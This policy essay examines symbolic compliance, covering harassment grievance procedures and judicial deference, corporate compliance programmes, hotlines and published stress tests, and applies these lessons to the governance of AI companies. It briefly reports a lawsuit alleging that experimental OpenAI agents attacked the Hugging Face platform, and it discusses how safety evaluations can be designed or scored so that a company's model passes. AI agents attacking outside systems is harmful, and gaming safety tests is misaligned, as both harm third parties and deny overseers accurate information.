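The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced the idea through personnel, management and legal journals from 1964 to 1989. As Krawiec recounts, the articles promised that a grievance procedure would keep employees from going to court, and that judges would be lenient with an employer that had one. Employers adopted the procedures, although they made almost no difference to the number of outside complaints. Under the law of the time, an employer was also usually liable for its managers'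 discrimination whatever procedures it had.

The law later came to support this advice. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court recognised that a hostile working environment could be discrimination. The bank had a grievance procedure, but it apparently required the employee to complain first to her supervisor, whom she was accusing. The Court didn't accept this procedure as a defence, but suggested that a better one might be. Before *Meritor*, employers had raised the defence in only 13 discrimination cases, and in six of them the court showed some willingness to consider it. Edelman and her colleagues counted 116 such cases afterwards. In 91% of these, the court indicated that a well-designed procedure could protect an employer, and in 36% the procedure did so.

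In 1998 the Court set out a formal defence in two cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. It covers harassment by a supervisor that didn't lead to something like dismissal or demotion. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. According to Marshall (2005), in *Idle Rights*, Kimberly Ellerth knew about her employer's policy but was afraid to complain. Krawiec cites surveys which found that only 2% to 15% of harassment victims use their employer's official procedure. So an employer can benefit from a procedure that its employees are afraid to use, unless the judge agrees that they had good reason to be afraid.

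The 36% figure also supports the other side. The procedure didn't protect the employer in almost two thirds of the cases, so judges weren't approving every procedure they saw. Krawiec doesn't assume that the procedures are useless either. They increased the number of complaints inside companies, perhaps because employees felt safer speaking up. Researchers can't count unreported harassment, so they can't easily tell whether harassment fell.

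### Judges who took the policy at its word

Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that judges get part of their idea of compliance from the organisations they are judging. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, made by taking every fiftieth opinion from a legal database of about 51,000. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure.

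The researchers wanted to know how often judges deferred to employers' policies. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a policy as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, either without asking whether the policy worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't. This definition is narrow because it excludes cases where the judge took even a cursory look at whether the policy worked.

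Deference still became common. Using the same sample, Krieger, Best and Edelman (*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, 2015) found deference in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In appeal court opinions, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Employees won at least something in 43% of all the cases. After adjustment for the type of case, the kind of plaintiff, the year and the judge's politics, each policy that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything. That would lower an even chance of winning to about one in four. The fall was only slightly larger, about 70%, for each policy that the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many policies as they examined and approved.

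In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), for example, the plaintiff was supposed to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The Supreme Court had criticised this flaw in 1986. The employer's policy also included no promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged both flaws but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

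Judges who have already made up their minds might mention a policy only to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues checked for this with 450 opinions in which the employer had asked for judgment without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. The association was just as strong, and the researchers think most of these judges didn't realise they were drawing an inference. They accept that they can't prove whether the deference came before the decision. The study is good evidence of what judges accept, but it provides little evidence of what happens in workplaces. It can't show how many of the winning employers had discriminated, because an innocent employer may have a bad policy.

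### The case for open-ended rules

Many legal scholars think gaps in the law are useful. Michael Dorf, one of the scholars Krawiec responds to, argues that courts can't remove ambiguity by interpreting a text more cleverly, so they should set a framework and let the people affected look for solutions that work. He approves of the harassment rulings because they have judges monitor how employers monitor their own workplaces.

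Susan Sturm studied experimental anti-discrimination programmes at Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot. She concluded that discrimination now often grows out of the habits of a particular workplace, and that a rule written by outsiders won't fit those habits well enough to change them. Jody Freeman sees regulation as a continuous negotiation in which companies and agencies exchange information. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite would let some companies write their own rules, monitor themselves and punish their own breaches, depending on the industry and the company's record. They would also include public interest groups in the negotiations between companies and regulators.

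All of them think that companies know things that regulators don't, and Krawiec doesn't really dispute it. She objects that a company may use its knowledge for its own benefit, and that a regulator without that knowledge won't notice. Sturm saw this danger and warned that judges and lawyers might rubber-stamp internal processes that don't work, and Krawiec replies that they already have. She questions whether other companies would behave like the three Sturm studied, but not what Sturm found at those three. Ayres and Braithwaite's public interest groups answer her better, because she too complains that hardly anyone represents the public while companies and advisers fill the gaps.

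Krawiec doesn't claim that negotiated governance always fails, and she concedes that forms of it other than compliance programmes, such as industry standard-setting, may do better. She accepts that specific rules have costs and are not always preferable to open standards. In her example of advisers filling gaps well, lawyers in Silicon Valley worked out sensible norms for venture capital deals, and many of those norms later spread across the country.

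Krawiec is much less forgiving of compliance programmes themselves. In a follow-up article, *Organizational Misconduct*, she argues that any system that ties a company's liability to its programme is likely to fail, because courts and agencies don't have enough information about whether such programmes work. Clearer wording wouldn't necessarily fix that problem.

### AI companies' own definitions

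The case for letting companies fill in vague criteria because they know more than officials is stronger for AI than for harassment. Any judge can understand why an employee wouldn't want to report harassment to the person who harassed her. Far fewer officials know how to test whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and many of the experts who do are employed by AI companies. But officials who can't design such a test will also struggle to recognize one that a company has designed so that its own model passes.

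AI companies write their own safety frameworks, including the level of danger at which they promise to act. Evaluators then judge the companies partly by those frameworks. Krawiec's third phase may also be under way, since a company that wants its framework to look normal can include each item on METR's list of common elements.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the office, which now enforces the EU's AI Act, also depends on definitions that companies supply. A company can gain a presumption that it complies with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code sets the stages at which companies must disclose information, but leaves them much freedom to decide what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification.

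One of her examples is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company trained to refuse dangerous requests. When OpenAI tested the model's capabilities, it had to decide how to score refusals. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous tasks, a model completes 20, tries and fails at 30, and refuses 50. If refusals count as failures, the model scores 20%. If the testers leave refusals out, it scores 40%, and if refusals count as successes, 70%. The testers could honestly report any of these figures, but a regulator who saw only one would learn little about how dangerous the model was.

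OpenAI filled a gap in the criteria cautiously by counting refusals as successes, which makes the model look more dangerous. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to some extent. But she worries that OpenAI's report on the model did not identify it as a judgement about which mistake is worse, rather than a technical detail, and that the company had no obligation to do so. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies have to make such judgements. Companies would still make the decisions, but they would have to report each one under a heading written by the regulator. This would make companies easier to compare, but it wouldn't help with judgements the regulator hadn't thought to list.

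### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to restructure so that it could eventually sell shares to the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated for a year and a half and negotiated at length with the company. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), he said that he had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI, the company being regulated, had helped to settle the terms, as in Krawiec's first phase.

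The agreement left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new for-profit company. It gave the foundation a year to appoint one more director who didn't sit on the company's board. It also required the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources.

A year later, critics who had written to Bonta in May 2026 about the board's lack of independence published an *OpenAI Report Card*. They wrote that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for control by the non-profit but "not the intent". The foundation had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. That raised the number of directors who sat only on the foundation's board from one to two, out of eleven. Two bankers who became directors in July joined both boards.

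Because OpenAI was in the middle of a safety scandal, the critics suspect that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move. Even if they are right, the appointment could do some good, because a director who understands the dangers may be more useful than several who don't. Its effect depends on whether two directors can change a decision that the other nine favour, which we can't tell from the directors' names alone.

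On safety, the critics' evidence is more mixed. They accuse OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams "since" the restructuring, but by their own account the closures took place over roughly two years, so some probably came before the agreement. They doubt that the safety committee has enough resources, mainly because its members are part-time directors, though they can't observe its work. They also report that OpenAI has asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. A company interested only in cosmetic compliance would be unlikely to ask for this, though the request would be more convincing if OpenAI had already commissioned such audits.

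Bonta no longer seems satisfied either. In November 2026 he sued both the foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. It accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, which rest on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

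The lawsuit does show that a company can get into trouble over standards it wrote for itself, as does a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. The group says OpenAI never published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less next time, because it is hard to catch a company breaking a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

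### Whether vagueness or publication does the damage

The harassment cases make publication seem like the smaller problem. Acting on mostly wrong advice, employers adopted grievance procedures for years before the Supreme Court suggested that these might protect them. Keeping the criterion secret couldn't have prevented this, because there wasn't one yet. Publication did speed up adoption, since after the 1998 rulings advisers could cite a real Supreme Court defence and more employers followed their advice.

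Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, names three contributors to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants. Publication is not among them. But precise wording helps only if somebody applies it. By the time of *Leopold*, the Supreme Court had publicly criticised complaint procedures that send a victim to her harasser, and the federal agency responsible for employment discrimination had issued guidelines against them, but the judge dismissed the guidelines as non-binding.

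OpenAI's agreement required one new director within a year. That term was precise enough for anyone to check, and OpenAI did what it required and no more. The agreement also required a properly resourced safety committee, but this term was vague, and a year later outsiders are still arguing about whether the foundation has complied.

The precise term is probably better, even though it was easy to satisfy. Anyone can see that two independent directors out of eleven is not many, and Bonta could ask for six next time. Critics of the safety committee have no such number. Bonta could give them one by requiring the committee to publish how many full-time staff it has and how many releases it has delayed, although a company could raise the second figure by delaying minor products for a day.

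## Studies of compliance programmes and corporate misconduct

Two published lists describe what a good compliance programme at an American company should contain. Judges use one when they set fines, and prosecutors use the other when they decide whether to bring charges. Companies have had more than thirty years to study the judges' list, so any improvement in conduct from publishing criteria should be visible in their records. Early researchers mostly found that companies with the listed items broke the law about as often as companies without them. Later researchers found a few features that do seem to help, but these are seldom the easiest to write down.

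### The judges' list

Judges use the list of compliance measures in the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, and following it can reduce a convicted company's fine. This matters because American companies are generally liable for crimes their employees commit, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) explains. Under the original 1991 list, companies were supposed to have basics such as a code and training, keep people prone to illegal activity out of positions of authority, enforce the code consistently, and respond to each breach in a way that would prevent another.

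The 1998 text, reproduced in the LSU Law Center's *Sentencing Guideline Standards for Compliance*, defines an effective programme as one that will "generally" prevent and detect crime, so a company doesn't lose the sentencing discount just because someone committed a crime. That is fair, since any large company will employ some offenders. But judges see only programmes that have failed at least once, and have to work out from their design how they perform the rest of the time.

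In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress told the U.S. Sentencing Commission to check that its guidelines were strong enough to deter corporate crime. Two years later, the Commission extended the training requirement to senior managers and specified what directors had to oversee. It also required companies to promote a "culture that encourages ethical conduct" (*Effective Compliance and Ethics Program*, 2008). The trade magazine Workforce warned readers that filling out forms and printing lists of course attendees would no longer reduce a penalty. Culture is harder to fake than an attendance list, but the term is vague, which gives a company's advisers more room to interpret it.

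The sentencing discount for effective compliance programmes remained rare after 2001. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Only 11 got credit for an effective programme, and 89.6% had no programme at all. The US Sentencing Commission's staff suggest that lacking an effective programme may contribute to prosecution.

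The figures are weak evidence on whether compliance programmes prevent misconduct. About 70% of these organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal programme whether or not they break the law. If 90% of similar law-abiding firms also lack one, the 89.6% figure doesn't show that programmes reduce misconduct. Prosecutors may also decline to charge companies with good programmes, and those companies would never appear in the count.

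If the percentage applies to all 4,946 organisations, roughly 500 had some kind of programme, and judges gave credit to 11 of them, or about one in fifty. Many had little chance of getting the discount, because the involvement of senior managers usually rules it out. Still, these judges don't seem to have rewarded every programme they saw, unlike some of the judges in the harassment cases.

The discount could now apply to very few companies. Courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, and used the guidelines' fine rules for only a third of them. For most large companies, the important decision is whether prosecutors bring charges at all. Bowman, in *Drifting Down the Dnieper with Prince Potemkin*, found little evidence that a compliance programme affects that decision either, but he wrote before the Justice Department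 published the questions its prosecutors ask.

### The prosecutors' questions

The U.S. Department of Justice's Fraud Section first published its questions about corporate compliance programmes in 2017. The section had no rigid formula, the legal news service PubKGroup reported at the time, but it listed common questions under topics such as training, risk assessment and investigations. The department has since revised the document several times, partly to be more transparent, according to Summerfield's *DOJ releases revised compliance guidance*. The latest version is the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

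Prosecutors start by asking broadly whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough money and authority behind it, and whether it works in practice. Their more detailed questions are mostly meant to find out what the company actually does, beyond what its paperwork says.

Prosecutors ask whether a company tests that employees know about its telephone hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether anyone has followed a report from start to finish. They also ask whether the company tracks which written policies employees open, how many compliance staff have left, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because those staff objected. In 2023 the Justice Department added questions about whether companies take back pay from wrongdoers and how they monitor business messages on personal phones, according to The HIPAA Journal's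 *DoJ Updates Guidance for the Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The 2024 version added questions about the risks of AI and other new technology and about how companies use data in their compliance work, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Recent Updates to the DOJ’s Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*.

Reading these questions in advance doesn't help a company much unless it acts on them early. A company can write a hotline policy the night before a meeting with prosecutors, but it can't produce three years of calls or a deal it turned down in 2022. Prosecutors can also demand the records and interview the people involved. The Future of Life Institute asks AI companies some similar questions but can't do either.

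Prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide whether to charge. Because they consider the later date, a company has a good reason to repair a bad programme, but also a reason to wait, since it can do some of the work after it gets caught.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bans American companies from bribing foreign officials. Prosecutions rose from an average of 2.4 firms a year in 1998–2006 to 12.6 a year afterwards, and most ended in a settlement. Yockey (2013) argued in *Choosing Governance in the FCPA Reform Debate* that companies therefore favour compliance programmes they can defend to enforcement officials later. These officials often don't know how bribery works in a particular business, so they look for standard features, and companies supply them. A company that wants to stop bribery might do better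 with something unusual, such as watching one risky agent closely, but this would be harder to explain to an official.

He wrote that before 2017, and the published questions may have helped since then, because they cover each company's own risks. Companies may instead have just learned to prepare longer files. Nobody seems to have measured whether misconduct fell after the department published the questions. In March 2026 the department issued a corporate enforcement policy for all its divisions except antitrust (Kelley Drye, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). The policy makes the rewards for reporting misconduct more uniform, but it is too recent to have produced much evidence.

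### What happened when researchers counted violations

Most research on compliance programmes measures how many companies have them or what employees think of them. When Krawiec reviewed the field in 2003, she found only three large studies that compared programmes with violations.

M. Cash Mathews (1987) examined the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980. She found that violations had little relationship to whether a company had a code of conduct or a means of enforcing it. Companies that made employees sign statements of compliance had more violations, as did those whose codes mentioned protecting the firm's reputation. Mathews suggested that law-abiding executives may not feel the need to convince anyone of their good name.

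Marie McKendall and John Wagner studied serious violations of environmental law at 80 American industrial companies for *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997). Companies in less profitable industries committed more of them. A company's ethical climate mattered only in combination with factors such as its size, its profits and how far it delegated decisions. None of these factors predicted minor violations. With 80 companies and many possible combinations, some of the patterns could easily be due to chance, and McKendall and Wagner claimed only "qualified support" for their theory.

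In 2002, McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers tested the judges' list almost item by item, comparing companies' compliance programmes with their violations of workplace-safety law over time. The programmes made no difference to violations in general. Among the other factors the researchers allowed for, only falling profits predicted more violations.

McKendall and her colleagues' one robust finding about programmes was that companies with more of the recommended items had more, not fewer, "wilful" and "repeat" violations. A violation is wilful if the employer knew it was breaking the rule or plainly didn't care, and a repeat if inspectors had already cited the employer for a similar violation. Managers are more likely to know about these than about a guard rail that has just come loose. McKendall and her colleagues speculated that some companies use programmes to hide managers'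 involvement or to reduce the company's liability for deliberate violations. Krawiec takes this as support for her view that programmes are often window dressing.

For *The Nature of the Relationship between Corporate Codes of Ethics and Behaviour* (2001), Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees, managers and ethics officers at four large Canadian companies for about an hour each. Most told him that their company's code of ethics hadn't changed their behaviour, and they couldn't give specific examples of when it had. Some had never looked at it. He concluded that codes can influence people but do so "on very rare occasions".

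A code of conduct could be worth having even if it rarely changes what employees do. Most employees never consider paying a bribe, so stopping one person in a thousand might be enough, and 57 interviews would probably miss that person. People also find it hard to recall something they didn't do. But the interviews do make it unlikely that codes guide employees' everyday decisions, though some of the companies that write them may hope they do.

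Survey evidence is more favourable to compliance programmes. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* reports that, in a sample of 613 American management accountants, those whose companies had a code saw less wrongdoing but were no more likely to report what they saw. Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2015), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, surveyed employees of a bank before and after it introduced ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees still reported seeing less unethical behaviour than before. The research group Ethical Systems, in *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, cites several industry surveys and concludes that programmes are at least somewhat successful.

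These results deserve some weight, because employees see things that no inspector does. But employees who have just learned that the company disapproves of something may become less willing to admit seeing it, even in a survey. And if conduct at a bank improves over two years, the training is only one of many possible reasons.

### Why a good programme can go with more violations

The 2002 finding is weaker evidence against compliance programmes than it seems, because companies don't adopt them at random. A company in trouble has more reason to adopt one, and some are forced to. Courts have ordered about a fifth of the organisations sentenced since 2000 to set up a programme.

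Suppose that 20 of 100 companies are troubled and commit five violations a year each, while the other 80 commit one each. A compliance programme cuts violations by 20% at any company that adopts it. If 15 of the troubled companies and 20 of the others adopt one, the adopters will average 2.2 violations a year and the rest 1.3. A researcher who compared the two groups would find about two thirds more violations per company among those with programmes, even though every programme reduced violations.

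Following companies over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because companies that were troubled before adopting a programme often stay troubled for years. Inspections are hard to evaluate for the same reason. In a report for the Justice Department, Simpson and Gibbs note that inspectors visit the worst offenders most often, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

A programme can also lead the authorities to learn of more violations, even when fewer occur. Suppose a company commits ten violations and the authorities learn of three. A programme then reduces the violations to eight, but employees now know the rules and complain when someone breaks them, so the authorities learn of four. The official count has risen by a third, although actual violations have fallen by a fifth.

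This explanation doesn't fully fit the 2002 study. If programmes simply exposed more violations, the number of ordinary violations should have risen too, and it didn't. But a programme might change how inspectors classify a violation. To call a violation wilful, they need evidence that managers knew the rule, and attendance sheets from a company's management training provide some. The same unguarded machine might count as an ordinary violation at a company without such records.

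The label "repeat" also misses many repeated violations. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues followed manufacturing plants for ten years after inspectors had cited them for breaking one of 91 common safety standards. Few violations were officially recorded as repeats, but plants broke the same standard again considerably more often than that. The official count therefore depends heavily on where inspectors look and how they fill in the form.

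So the finding is only weak evidence that programmes cause deliberate violations, or even that companies use them as cover. The lack of any general effect is more informative, though these problems affect it too. Selection could have masked a modest benefit, but it is less likely to have masked a large one in three studies covering different violations, decades and companies.

### The missing comparison

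None of this research can isolate the effect of publishing a list. Mathews's data end in 1980, eleven years before the guidelines took effect, so the companies she studied couldn't have been copying them. By 2002 every American company could read the list, so there was no comparison group. Companies with more of the listed items may have followed the guidelines, copied a competitor, or thought of the items themselves.

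Publication changed what companies adopted. In a 2000 survey of ethics officers, which Krawiec cites, 53% said the guidelines had "a lot of influence" on their organisation's commitment to ethics. Another survey she cites, of America's thousand largest companies, found that most had chosen the cheaper and possibly more symbolic activities. By then, more than 90% of the five hundred largest had some sort of ethics code.

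Critics of the guidelines are more confident about the effect on corporate conduct than the data allow. Arlen (2012) concluded that the guidelines don't achieve their objective, although they offer lower penalties to companies that adopt effective programmes, report their own crimes and cooperate. Stucke, in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs*, points out that corporate crime and ineffective compliance persist despite this incentive. Both may be right, but crime would persist under a fairly good policy as well, and no one knows how much there would have been without the list.

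A researcher could get closer to an answer by comparing items on the list with similar items that aren't on it, or by following companies through a change such as the one in 2004. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) complain in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* that even the broader comparison between punishing companies and encouraging them to police themselves has received little study.

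### Putting someone in charge

The 2002 study measured every part of the recommended programme except the appointment of a specific person to run it. That omission may have been unlucky, because putting a specific person in charge is one of the best-supported features.

The evidence comes from diversity programmes, which American employers often adopted to protect themselves against discrimination claims. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) matched the history of these programmes at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with the figures that employers must file with the government on the race and sex of their staff. They then looked at who became a manager after each measure began. Because they could compare each workplace with its own past, permanent differences between good and bad employers affected their results less than those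 of earlier studies.

Diversity training and performance reviews that graded managers on diversity were the least effective. Mentoring and networking were somewhat more effective. White women, Black women and Black men saw the broadest gains when an employer made someone responsible for results, through a plan with targets, a committee or a full-time member of staff. Training and mentoring also worked better where employers had done this.

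That fits earlier research on training. Krawiec describes a review of twenty studies by Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn, which found that diversity training often made people more aware of the subject but showed little sign of changing their behaviour. A committee that meets every quarter to ask why the company has promoted no women is more likely to change something, perhaps because somebody has to answer its questions.

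The number of women in management isn't a count of violations, and an employer could raise it for other reasons. Employers who appoint a committee may also have already decided to change. But the figures at least measure what happened to people, so an employer can't improve them just by rewriting a policy.

Dobbin and Kalev (2019) used the same approach to study harassment in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, with data on 805 companies over 32 years. Women often leave a job after someone harasses them, so a programme that reduces harassment should leave a company with more women managers. Companies had more women managers after they trained managers to notice trouble and step in. They had fewer after they trained all employees in what the rules forbid, and also after they set up grievance procedures, which courts had rewarded for years. Dobbin and Kalev point to surveys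 in which people who complained often faced retaliation and seldom got a satisfactory result.

The measure is indirect, and women managers leave for many other reasons. Even so, it is troubling that the two kinds of training lead to opposite results. An evaluator who asked only whether a company trains its staff on harassment would give both kinds the same mark.

When asked what prevents misconduct, managers usually point to leadership. In one survey that Krawiec cites, 98.8% of managers ranked support from top management above codes and training. Managers have an obvious reason to overstate their own importance, but Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen reached a similar conclusion with a more careful survey of 999 large Australian businesses subject to competition and consumer law. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), they reported that most had put only part of a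 compliance system in place, often half-heartedly, and that businesses with experience of enforcement had done more. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), they found that the formal parts of a system were associated with somewhat better compliance management in practice, but that managers' values and the resources they provided also mattered. Because the companies were describing themselves, the 2009 findings could partly reflect a tendency among some of them to give favourable answers.

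### Testing whether the hotline works

Companies often measure their compliance programmes in ways that can't reveal failure. Hui Chen, who had helped write the Justice Department's questions, and the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes complained in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that companies count how many employees finish a training course. A completion rate of 98% doesn't measure whether employees learned anything. Testing what they remember a few months later would be more informative, and comparing violations between offices that had the training and offices still waiting for it would be more informative still.

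For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes then tested the integrity hotlines of nearly 250 firms by contacting them, which required no help from the firms. At about a fifth of them, problems such as a disconnected phone line or a wrong email address hindered reporting. These firms could still have truthfully told an evaluator that they had a hotline.

Internal hotlines seem to be useful when employees use them. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used records from a large hotline provider and found that companies whose employees made more reports went on to face fewer government fines and lawsuits, and to pay smaller amounts. These results suggest that a large number of reports is more often a good sign than a bad one, presumably because the company hears about problems while it can still fix them. Some of the difference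 may exist because these companies were better run to begin with, so their employees trusted the hotline.

The number of reports is therefore awkward to use for grading companies. If an evaluator of AI companies awarded points for more reports, a company could ask its staff to submit a few trivial ones each. The number is informative now partly because few people have had a reason to manipulate it. Calling the hotline, as Soltes did, is harder to game because the easiest way for a company to pass is to make sure someone answers the phone.

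### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel came closest to testing when a written promise changes a company's conduct. The US Environmental Protection Agency lowers penalties for companies that find and report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept that commitment.

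Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. These results are compatible because regular inspections make it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, while a company that makes a promise under threat may only want the threat to go away.

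A companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that sites which reported their own violations and committed to self-policing improved on the whole in both legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had inspected these sites less in response to the reports, and the improvement suggests that this was reasonable. So self-policing isn't always cosmetic, and a voluntary report can be an honest signal. The reports may have been honest partly because a company took a risk by admitting it had broken the law.

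Sites with a poor record were much less likely to keep their commitments. If AI companies are similar, published criteria will do more to improve safety at companies that were already fairly careful than at the ones that worry evaluators most.

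## Published tests in banking, vehicle emissions and health care

Researchers who study compliance programmes mostly have to rely on counts of detected violations. But regulators of banks, cars, nursing homes and hospitals publish tests that produce a score, and people have sometimes compared that score with an independent record, such as a fuel receipt or a hospital bill. Several of these tests failed badly, though not always because of gaming.

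### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law gave them a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, and required it to design a stress test to determine how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) they needed. The regulator had to consult the public on the test, publish it, and make it specific enough that anyone with the data could run it. It published every equation. Its acting director told Congress that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements.

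The test took effect in 2002. Both companies passed it by a wide margin in every quarter for six years. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* (2016), a commentary by academic economists, treats this as a case of gaming. Its evidence is two passages from Frame, Gerardi and Willen, who studied the episode in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). But both passages discuss why the regulator didn't change its model, and neither describes anything the companies did to exploit it.

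Frame and his co-authors rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They ran the published equations on commercial data about the companies' loans. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the equations predicted. The regulator had estimated the equations from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and it never re-estimated them.

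The researchers then re-estimated the equations every quarter using recent loans, as the regulator could have done. In another version, they added information that mortgage researchers already used, such as credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices. The table shows the losses each version predicted under the regulator's scenario for a housing slump. The law required capital of at least 0.45% of the loans the companies guaranteed.

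| Version of the model | Expected loss when the government took over | When the expected loss first passed 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

Routine maintenance would have given the regulator about nine months' more warning. The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for two and a half years and then fall 11% from their peak, but they actually fell 18%. The fullest model would have given a warning in the third quarter of 2006 if it had used the actual path of prices, but nobody knew that path then. Frame and colleagues don't condemn the test for this, since preparing companies for every imaginable disaster might cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of the assumption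 that prices would rise at first, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years.

The test also covered only existing loans. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 would have missed them even with perfect equations.

All of these problems could have arisen without gaming, and there are two reasons to doubt that gaming played a large part. First, the companies had little to gain from it. Freddie Mac's capital requirement under the stress test stayed below 2% of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while a simpler legal minimum required 3% to 4.5%, so lowering the stress test requirement would not have reduced the capital it had to hold. Second, adding borrowers' credit scores and proof of income to the model made little difference to the predicted defaults, when it should have raised them a lot if the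 companies had been stocking up on loans whose dangers the model couldn't detect. Unemployment and local house prices mattered much more.

This doesn't clear the companies completely. The study covers one type of loan, and Frame and colleagues point out that the published model would have let the companies take risks it didn't capture. They also think the published model weakened the companies' incentive to invest in their own risk management by turning the test into a "compliance exercise".

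Publication probably helped to freeze the model, because every material change meant publishing new equations and consulting on them. Frame and colleagues regard the duty to publish as "fairly innocuous" in itself, and put more weight on the duty to let anyone reproduce the results. The regulator was also weak. Congress set its budget each year, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were among the best-connected lobbyists in Washington. After the regulator investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, the regulator's initial 2005 budget withheld money until its director was replaced. A regulator this weak might also have left the model unchanged if it had been secret.

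A non-profit that grades AI companies can change a question without asking anyone, so the legal obstacle applies mainly to regulators. But graders also like to keep their questions stable. Six years of neglect ruined a model of mortgages, even though mortgages change slowly. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models would go out of date much faster.

### The Federal Reserve opens its stress test

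The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has run stress tests on the largest banks since 2009. The results help determine each bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold in case of a severe recession. According to Money and Banking, banks in 2016 knew which date's balance sheet the Fed would test, but they learned the details of the hypothetical recession only after that date and never saw the models. The Fed decided in 2019 to disclose more about its models, although some commenters had warned that banks could use the information to reverse-engineer the test.

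Banking groups wanted more than this and sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its models in full and proposed to let the public comment on them. Its board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

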